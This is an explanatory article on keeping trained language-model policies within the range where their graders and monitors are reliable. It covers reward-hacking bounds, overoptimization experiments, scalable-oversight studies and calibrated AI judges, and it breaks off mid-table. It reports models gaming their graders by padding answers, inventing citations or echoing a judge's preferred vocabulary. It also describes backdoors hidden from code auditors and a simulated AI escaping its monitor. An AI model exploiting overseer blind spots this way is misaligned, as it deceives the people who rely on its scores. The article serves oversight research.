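# Keeping a trained policy within the region where its overseer is competent

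## Why an overseer's reliability depends on what it is asked to judge

After a language model or AI agent has learned to predict text, developers train it partly by grading its answers. The model answers many prompts, a grader scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which people recognise far more easily than they can specify. Its weak point is that the grader scores some kinds of answer more accurately than others. Because training changes the model's answers, it can shift them from kinds the grader scores accurately to kinds it gets wrong.

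### Policies and overseers

Researchers call the model in training a *policy*. For each input, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. An output can be a chatbot's response to a prompt or a tool-using agent's whole sequence of actions. An *overseer* is whatever scores or approves the outputs. The *true reward* is the quality the developers care about, which the overseer's score only estimates.

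The most common overseer in the research literature is a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and a neural network learns to score each response. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring response. The network learns from a limited set of comparisons and picks up whatever features correlated with approval in them. Length is the standard example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this pattern, and policies trained against it pad their answers.

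An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades outputs, usually against written criteria. It costs much less than human labour, but it has its own blind spots and stylistic preferences, and text planted in an output can sway its verdict. A monitor reads an agent's actions, or the reasoning a model writes before answering, and flags apparent misconduct. Its errors come largely from missing information, since models often leave the hints they relied on out of their written reasoning. Human raters have limited time and expertise, and they tend to favour answers that agree with them. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be very dependable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

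Two procedures push outputs towards high scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters.

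### How selection finds the errors

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 20 are excellent. An overseer sorts them into excellent and ordinary, and gets 95% of each group right. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 excellent answers, but also labels 49 of the 980 ordinary ones as excellent. It is right about 950 of the 1,000 answers overall, but wrong about 49 of the 68 it labels excellent, which means that 72% of the answers that earn the reward are ordinary.

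Training makes answers like those 68 more common, and the share that the overseer misjudged then grows. Say most of the 49 share a trait, such as a confident citation of a source that does not exist. Inventing a citation is easier than writing an excellent answer, so the policy may soon do it every time. The overseer's accuracy on the policy's outputs then falls towards zero although the overseer has not changed, and retesting it on the original thousand answers would still show 95%. The excellent answer that the overseer missed does far less damage, because training does not push the policy to produce more like it.

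Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons set aside for testing cannot by itself guarantee a good policy. The model must also be reliable on the kinds of output that optimization will lead to. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected test error does guarantee a policy close to the best achievable, even in the worst case. But for any fixed test error, however small, there are situations in which the resulting policy falls far short. They attribute this mainly to the shift in outputs that optimization causes.

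Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case small enough to compute exactly. A policy has five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The overseer's average error, weighted by how often each output occurs, is only about 0.05. A single unselected draw has an expected true reward of 0.31. Best-of-N improves on that at first because it picks *c* over *a* and *b*, and true reward peaks at about 0.68 with eight samples. With more samples, the pool is more likely to contain a *d* or an *e*, which the overseer prefers. True reward drops to 0.29 by a hundred samples, slightly below the result with no selection, and approaches 0.10 as the number of samples grows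 further. The output responsible appears only once in two hundred draws, so it would barely affect the score on an ordinary accuracy test.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through behaviour that the designers do not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy (the measurable stand-in for the true reward) unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Overoptimization* is a narrower term for the stage at which the score keeps rising while true reward falls. A policy can hack its reward without reaching that stage. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the quality of rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying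 defects had not changed.

### The 2022 experiments on overoptimization

Practitioners had often seen overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true reward by definition. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

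"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that as the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened, and then fell. The paper measured this distance by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The curves were regular enough to predict. A formula for best-of-N, chosen from data on up to 1,000 samples, still held when the experiment was extended to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

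The gold score falls instead of levelling off, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs drifting outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They again use length as the example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit, which is wrong only at lengths the data never contained. They drew this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the gold score.

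A gold reward model also cannot reveal where human judgements depart from what people want, and it may share errors with proxies built on the same architecture. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an overseer deliberately, and the paper warned that its curves might break down for systems that can. The basic pattern has reappeared elsewhere, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. In slides for a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes it as the recurring pattern of training runs, in which the reward climbs and the run looks healthy while independent evaluations peak and then decline.

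### What the surveys of 2026 add

In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three interacting forces, an account they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. First, a score compresses a complex goal into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same mark. Second, strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that score well because of such confusions. Third, when developers repair the overseer and train again, the policy and overseer can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues describe hacking as an inevitable result of optimizing under these conditions.

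That claim is too strong. Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, observes that a single number can rank outputs perfectly for a given task, and that an overseer which overrates every output by the same amount does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors affect high-scoring outputs that the policy can reach.

How often models exploit flaws in their scoring is hard to state in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a tool-use benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls the comparison suggestive and advises against pooling such rates, because they depend on the task and on the software around the model.

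### Widening the overseer's reach or restricting the policy

One response is to widen the range of outputs that the overseer can judge. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but does not by itself let people reliably evaluate harder tasks. Leike proposed using AI assistants to close this gap in levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks unaided. For level-two tasks, they need an assistant that has been trained only on level-one tasks. For example, a person who cannot find the bugs in a large code base may still be able to confirm a bug that an assistant points out. Further levels repeat the step. Leike acknowledged that knowing when to trust the assistant is a serious difficulty, since a system might recognise that a task is beyond its overseer and stop acting as intended.

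A member of the audience asked why developers should not simply build systems whose outputs stay at level two, and Leike agreed that this "would get us very far". This is the other response, restricting the policy to what its overseer can already judge. The two responses combine easily. In the question, an assistant first extends what people can check, and the policy then stays within that range. The restrictive methods that Wang and colleagues list include budgets on how far a policy may drift and penalties on outputs unlike the overseer's training data. Restriction does not require a better overseer, but developers must know where the present one is reliable, and they give up any good outputs outside that region.

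An overseer's *competence region*, where it is reliable, can be a set of outputs or a set of distributions. A region of outputs contains the individual answers on which the overseer's error stays below a stated level. In the five-output example, with the level at 0.2, these are *a*, *b* and *c*. A region of distributions contains the policies on which the overseer's average error is low. The starting policy belongs to such a region because the overseer's average error on it is 0.05, even though 4% of its answers are *d* or *e*. A policy that always answered *c* would stay within the region of outputs despite being far from the starting policy.

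Distance from the starting policy is the usual but imperfect way to define a region of distributions. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the overseer wrongly gives the second one full marks. Shifting the policy heavily towards the first output produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and cuts the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting it slightly towards the second produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average overrating to 0.40. Any distance limit loose enough to permit the harmless shift would therefore also permit the harmful one. A filter on individual outputs could block the second output regardless of how far the policy had moved, provided something other than the overseer's score could identify it.

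## How far a policy can move before the overseer's error matters

Limiting how far a policy moves can cap the harm from a shift, though it cannot separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. If developers know an overseer's typical error on one distribution of outputs and how far a second distribution is from the first, they can calculate the largest average error the overseer could make on the second. The calculation assumes nothing about how the overseer works.

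### The coverage bound

Take a single prompt. Write q(y) for the probability of an output y under the reference distribution, p(y) for its probability under the policy, and d(y) for the size of the overseer's error on it, meaning the gap between score and true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the overseer's accuracy by its mean squared error on the reference distribution:

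e² = Σ q(y) d(y)²

What matters after training is the average error on the policy's own outputs, Σ p(y) d(y). The first step, a change of measure, rewrites this as an average over the reference distribution. It weights each output by the ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y), which is 3 for an output that the policy produces three times as often as the reference does:

Σ p(y) d(y) = Σ q(y) w(y) d(y)

The second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product never exceeds the product of the two root-mean-squares:

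Σ q(y) w(y) d(y) ≤ √(Σ q(y) w(y)²) × √(Σ q(y) d(y)²)

The last factor is e. The sum under the first root is the coverage, C. It is the average squared ratio under the reference distribution, which is the same number as the average ratio under the policy. So:

average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √(C × e²)

Coverage equals 1 when the two distributions are identical, and in general it is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in their definition of that divergence, so in their notation C is 1 plus twice the divergence.)

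The inequality explicitly defines a competence region of distributions. A developer who can tolerate an average error of t can accept any policy whose coverage C is at most (t/e)². If e is 0.05 and t is 0.2, C can be as high as 16. The inequality also guarantees that the policy's average true reward is at least its average score minus √(C × e²).

Wahi's five-output example shows how tight the ceiling is. In it, e is about 0.126, well above the plain average error of 0.05, because squaring gives more weight to the rare outputs that the overseer badly overrates.

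| Policy | Coverage C | Ceiling on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Best of 8 samples | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Always the best output | 6.3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Best of 100 samples | 41 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Always the rarest output | 200 | 1.78 | 0.90 |

Best-of-N's error comes close to the ceiling because selecting on the score shifts probability towards the outputs with large errors. The policy that always gives the best output moves further than best-of-8 but has less than half its error. For the policy that always gives the rarest output, the ceiling is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error on this scale.

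### Coverage of best-of-N selection

For best-of-N, C has a simple formula that does not depend on the prompt or the model. Rank every possible output by the overseer's score and express its position as a percentile u between 0 and 1. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u to the power N. Its density at u is therefore N times u to the power N−1, and this density is the ratio w. Averaging its square over all percentiles gives

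C = N²/(2N−1)

which is close to N/2 once N is large. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the equivalent chi-squared figure, (N−1)²/(2N−1), by a different route and shows that it remains an upper limit under weaker conditions. Ties can only make the coverage smaller, as in the five-output example, where best-of-100 has a coverage of 41 and the formula gives 50.

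With e = 0.05, drawing four samples gives C = 16/7 and allows an average error of about 0.08. Drawing 100 samples raises C to about 50 and the allowed average error to about 0.35. To keep the average error under a tolerance of 0.2, a developer could draw at most 31 samples.

### Whether a cleverer method could escape the bound

The coverage bound limits the overseer's error, but developers care about lost quality. Suppose a method returns a policy whose average score from the overseer is at least as high as a rival policy's. The overseer might overrate the returned policy and underrate the rival, so the returned policy's true reward can fall short of the rival's by at most the sum of the two average errors. The coverage bound limits each of these errors, so it also limits the lost quality.

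Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. Their Proposition 2.3 holds for any prompt, any reference policy and any method of choosing outputs. Pick a coverage level K that is at least 16 and no more than the largest coverage any policy could have, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest output. Then there exist a true reward, an overseer whose mean squared error on the reference distribution is at most e², and a rival policy with coverage of at most K, such that the method's policy falls short of the rival by at least

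¼ × √(K × e²)

With e = 0.05 and K = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125.

The proof uses an overseer that gives every output the same score, so the scores contain no information. Any method either moves far from the reference policy (to a coverage above K/8) or stays fairly near it. If it moves far, there is a true reward, consistent with the scores and the error level, under which it should have stayed at the reference policy. If it stays near, there is another such reward under which a distant policy would have been much better. The proof shows that every method has at least one bad case, in a construction where true rewards can take any real value. It does not show that such cases are common.

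Huang and colleagues also give a selection method based on chi-squared divergence whose worst case matches this limit up to a constant. Best-of-N does not match it, because N has to be large enough to include good outputs but small enough to avoid the overseer's mistakes. Even the best N can leave a shortfall that shrinks only as e to the power 2/3, which is about 0.14 for e = 0.05, ignoring constants.

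### The version with KL divergence

Most practical training limits KL divergence instead of coverage. A second bound applies here, but it needs an assumption about how often large errors occur. The error is now signed, with overrating counted as positive. Let m be its average on the reference distribution. Errors are *sub-Gaussian* with scale s if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Formally, for every number λ, the logarithm of the reference average of exp(λ × (error − m)) is at most λ²s²/2.

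The derivation starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any quantity and any λ above zero. The policy's average of λ times the quantity is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference average of exp(λ × quantity). Putting in the error, using the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by λ gives

policy's average error − m ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 KL)/s, where it equals

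s × √(2 KL)

When m is zero, this is an upper bound on the average error itself. A non-zero m matters little for selection, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Mroueh applies the same argument to the score rather than the error. Experiments had found that scores rise roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and Mroueh shows that the tails of the reference policy's scores set this rate as an upper limit, so a better training algorithm could not exceed it.

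For best-of-N with continuous scores, KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. The two ceilings then compare as follows:

| Samples N | Coverage C | Coverage ceiling (e = 0.05) | KL divergence | KL ceiling (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.35 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.12 | 5.91 | 0.17 |

A tolerance of 0.2, which allowed 31 samples under the coverage bound, allows about 8,100 under the KL bound. Longer outputs widen the gap, because coverage multiplies across tokens while KL divergence adds. If each token has a coverage of 1.01 and the tokens are independent, a 500-token answer has a coverage of about 145 but a KL divergence of only about 2.5.

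The KL bound allows this much movement only because of what it assumes about s, which an ordinary accuracy test does not measure. For example, an overseer that judges perfectly except on one output in 10,000, which it overrates by 1, has a root-mean-square error e of 0.01. A policy that always gives the misjudged output has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, and an average error of 1. The KL bound holds for this policy only if s is at least 0.23, which is 23 times e. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, s = 1 is always large enough, but the bound then permits the maximum error at a KL divergence of just 0.5.

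This is because chi-squared divergence penalises increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) works out how far a policy can raise the probability of an output that starts at a small value δ. A fixed limit on chi-squared divergence lets the probability rise only to the order of √δ, while a fixed limit on KL divergence lets it reach the order of 1/log(1/δ), which shrinks far more slowly as δ falls. If the output starts at one in a million and both limits are 1, its probability can rise to about one in a thousand under the chi-squared limit and nearly one in ten under the KL limit.

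### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Incomes and financial returns are the usual examples. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence may give no protection if an overseer's scores are heavy-tailed.

The construction starts with the reference policy, a high threshold t and a constant c. It scales up the probability of every output scoring above t until their total probability is c/t, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs slightly to compensate. The outputs above the threshold each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than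 t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the chance of a reference output scoring above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the construction raises the probability of the favoured outputs from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the favoured outputs appear only once in 100,000 answers and the average score still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is now 0.0003. If the tail were exponential instead, with a chance of exp(−t), the same construction would raise the average score by about 10, at a KL divergence of about 10, for either threshold.

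If the true reward has light tails, this extra score is entirely overseer error, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Coverage captures the change that KL divergence misses. In the numerical example it is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one. The coverage bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as e is finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalises this using Rényi divergence, a family of distances whose order-2 member is the logarithm of C. It proves that limiting this divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad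 class of heavy tails. In this class the chance that a score exceeds t falls like exp(−t^θ), where θ = 2 corresponds to a normal distribution and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed. The highest of N scores can grow like (log N)^(1/θ). For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 2.6 when θ is 2 and about 48 when θ is ½.

The theorem's practical importance is less clear. It shows that bad policies exist within any KL limit, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues note that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem. Clipping scores to a fixed range is an easy way to bound the reward, but it has a drawback where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than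 a large one.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested open reward models and found that they looked mostly light-tailed. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, although its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found none that would let a policy raise its score much with a small KL divergence. A policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot exclude a heavy tail further out.

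Light-tailed errors are not enough to keep true reward rising either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can grow without limit under a weakening KL penalty if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their 2022 experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence condition failed. In their simple example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The overseer is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but makes large, unbiased errors on the middling outputs in between. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with lucky errors. As selection on the score gets stronger, average true reward therefore levels off at the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above the mean.

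### The dispute over squared error

Everything above assumes that an overseer can be described by numerical errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that mean squared error is the wrong measure for most reward models. Doubling every score changes e but not which output best-of-N selects. When people only compare pairs of responses, nobody observes a numerical true reward, so it is doubtful that one exists beyond the ranking.

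The 2025 paper, which Block also co-wrote, acknowledged that squared error might not be the tightest measure and that its bounds might be conservative. The 2026 paper replaces squared error with *pairwise error*, the chance that the overseer and the true reward rank two reference outputs differently, with ties counting half. It also replaces average true reward with *win rate*, the chance that the policy's output beats one from the reference policy.

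Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as common as before, so the overseer's estimate of its win rate can differ from the true win rate by at most N times the pairwise error. An overseer that misorders 1% of pairs can therefore misjudge the win rate of best-of-4 by at most four percentage points. At N = 100, the limit is 100 points, which is no constraint at all. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the disagreements gives a second limit, the square root of the product of C and the pairwise error, which is about 71 points at N = 100.

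Best-of-N fares better when judged by win rate, because the earlier result against it relied on rare outputs with very high true reward, which barely affect this measure. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen N, best-of-N's shortfall in win rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method could guarantee. They also construct cases in which the chi-squared method does worse than a simple rule that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of samples. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, because the term N times the pairwise error grows with N.

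A small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or vice versa. An overseer that multiplies every true reward by ten has no pairwise error but a large squared error. If most outputs are almost equally good, a little noise can scramble their order while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about average true reward.

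The choice between win rate and average reward therefore depends on the task. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose quality is mostly a matter of which answers people prefer. It is a poor measure when failures are rare but severe, because a policy that gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a disastrous one the hundredth time still has a win rate of 99%. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the choice matters little because the two measures are effectively equivalent.

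### Where the bound is loose and what it requires

The coverage bound is a worst case. A policy reaches the ceiling only if it has raised each output's probability in proportion to the overseer's error on that output. Real selection can stay far below the ceiling, as Huang and colleagues found when they ran best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples from Mistral-7B, a small open model. At that N, coverage can be as high as about 4,096, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the ceiling rules out nothing unless e is below 0.016. Relative to a single draw, selecting with a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 12%, a drop the theory allows, while selecting with a much better one, ARMO-RM, raised accuracy by 64%.

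The scores on a sample problem suggest why. When ARMO-RM scored answers from another small model, the highest-scoring answer was right, so selecting the top answer from a large enough sample would always give a right one. Neither e nor C measures whether ARMO-RM's errors fall among the highest-scoring answers, so a developer who relied on the bound alone would have stopped far too early.

The bound also requires a reference distribution on which someone has measured the error. Both e and C are defined for a single prompt, so an overseer whose e is low on average may still have a high e on a given prompt. If the policy produces an output that the reference distribution never does, coverage is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Measuring e on a finite sample can also miss rare errors. The overseer that misjudges one output in 10,000 would make no mistakes on a test of 1,000 reference outputs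 about nine times in ten. Its measured e would then be zero, and the formula would set no limit on how far a policy could move.

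## Measuring where an overseer is reliable

Setting a limit on how far a policy may move depends on measuring the overseer's error at the starting point. Developers do this by comparing the overseer's verdicts with *trusted labels* on cases held back from its training. Trusted labels are judgements the developers have independent reason to believe, such as those from an answer key or the majority vote of several careful raters.

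### Labels by task type and difficulty

A single accuracy figure hides large differences between tasks. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested open language models as judges that had to pick which of two responses people preferred. A judge with 32 billion parameters was right 89% of the time on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons for reward models, but only 78% of the time on MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn conversations. Using a stronger judge also improves reliability more on some tasks than on others. The 32-billion-parameter judge beat a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family by nine percentage points on RewardBench, but by less than three on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers.

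Measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each type of task takes many labels. If a judge gets 80% of 2,000 labeled cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. Splitting those cases evenly into 20 combinations of task type and difficulty leaves 100 in each, with a margin of about 8 points. There is also a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 estimates is off by more than its margin.

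### Sandwiching

Overseers are most needed on tasks people can't do themselves, where trusted labels are also harder to collect. *Sandwiching* is a way to study this case. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the overseer but less capable than experts. The overseer tries to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration. Participants answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY benchmark. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. The researchers used answer keys in place of the experts.

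| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because these sounded plausible and participants could not check them.

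The experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided, which left four participants per task. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. An overseer of a more capable system would not have that feedback.

Later results have been mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies in which structured assistance gave no overall advantage over consulting the model directly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used weaker language models to judge expert-level science questions on which two stronger models disagreed. After a standard debate between the stronger models, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. When the stronger models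 instead worked together to resolve their disagreement, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. The second method assumes that the models are broadly honest, so this result is little evidence of how well an overseer would judge a policy that has learned to mislead it.

### How the capability gap affects oversight

Sandwiching measures an overseer against one model at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as the gap between the two widens. They had language models of varying strength play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it. Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, an overseer rated D points below its adversary wins with probability

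1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

which is 50% for equal ratings and 9% for a deficit of 400 points. Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden killer among them | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
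| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the adversary faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | The monitor improves, the adversary barely does | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones.

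The percentages are estimates for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead of it in the game, and game ratings rise one for one with general ratings. Covering the whole gap in one step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 16%.

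The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points. Engels and colleagues read the estimates off fitted lines, assuming the lines continue and each step is independent of the others. The debate figure is also less impressive than it looks, since a judge that picks a side at random wins half the time. The differences between games are better supported, and they mean that a developer cannot measure how an overseer performs against stronger models on one task and assume the result holds for another.

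### Letting the judge abstain

Breaking results down by task requires developers to choose the categories in advance. *Selective evaluation* sorts cases by the overseer's confidence instead, and lets it decline to judge those on which it is likely to be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for AI judges that comes with a statistical guarantee. It works as follows:

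1. Collect a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled, from the same source as the cases the judge will face later. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the judge on each comparison, and record its verdict and a confidence score.
3. Decide what error rate to tolerate among accepted verdicts, say 10%, and what chance of missing that target, say 5%.
4. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Count the verdicts that pass it and the errors among them, then calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably consistent with those counts.
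5. Lower the threshold in small steps while this upper bound stays within the tolerance, and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. On new cases, accept verdicts that reach the threshold and abstain on the rest.

The calculation in step 4 allows for luck. Suppose the judge accepts 300 calibration cases and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were R, the chance of such a record would be (1 − R)^300. This chance is 5% when

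R = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, even though the observed rate is zero. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and five errors would raise it to about 3.5%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the judge would need about 3,000 accepted cases with no errors.

The fixed order in step 5 matters because a developer who tried many thresholds and kept the best-looking one would probably find one that passed by luck. With a fixed order, the search can choose a threshold with too high an error rate only if the first such threshold it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Jung and colleagues compared the procedure with choosing a threshold at which the observed error met the target. Over 1,000 random splits of a summarisation dataset, this simple rule with GPT-4 as judge reached the target of 90% agreement with people in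 47.5% of splits. The full procedure, set to succeed 90% of the time, reached it in 90.8%.

The bound is an average over all accepted cases, so an error rate of 1% could mean that the judge is always wrong about one kind of answer that makes up 1% of what it accepts. Developers still need to break down the error rate by task to find such concentrated errors.

### Confidence scores and the share of cases accepted

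The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the judge then has to abstain on most cases. The probability that a language model assigns to its own verdict is a weak score because it tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues found an average gap of 22 percentage points between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on one chat benchmark. They cut this to under 10 points by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's past preferences, and averaging the results.

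SCOPE uses a score that takes less compute, since it requires only two runs of the judge. The judge compares the same two responses in both orders, because many judges are biased toward whichever response comes first. If it gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but 35% when A comes second, the average is 65%. SCOPE converts this average into an uncertainty score, which is highest when the average is 50%.

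Its rule for choosing a threshold is also more permissive. With a tolerance of 10%, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a score and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. Badshah and colleagues choose the loosest threshold that leaves the score at 1 or more, so that an error on the next case would not make it negative. With 300 accepted cases, this allows 29 errors, whereas requiring a 95% upper bound of at most 10% on the error rate allows only 21. The guarantee is weaker, because the error rate stays within 10% on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer with an unlucky set may exceed it.

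| Benchmark | Judge | Error with no abstention | Share accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
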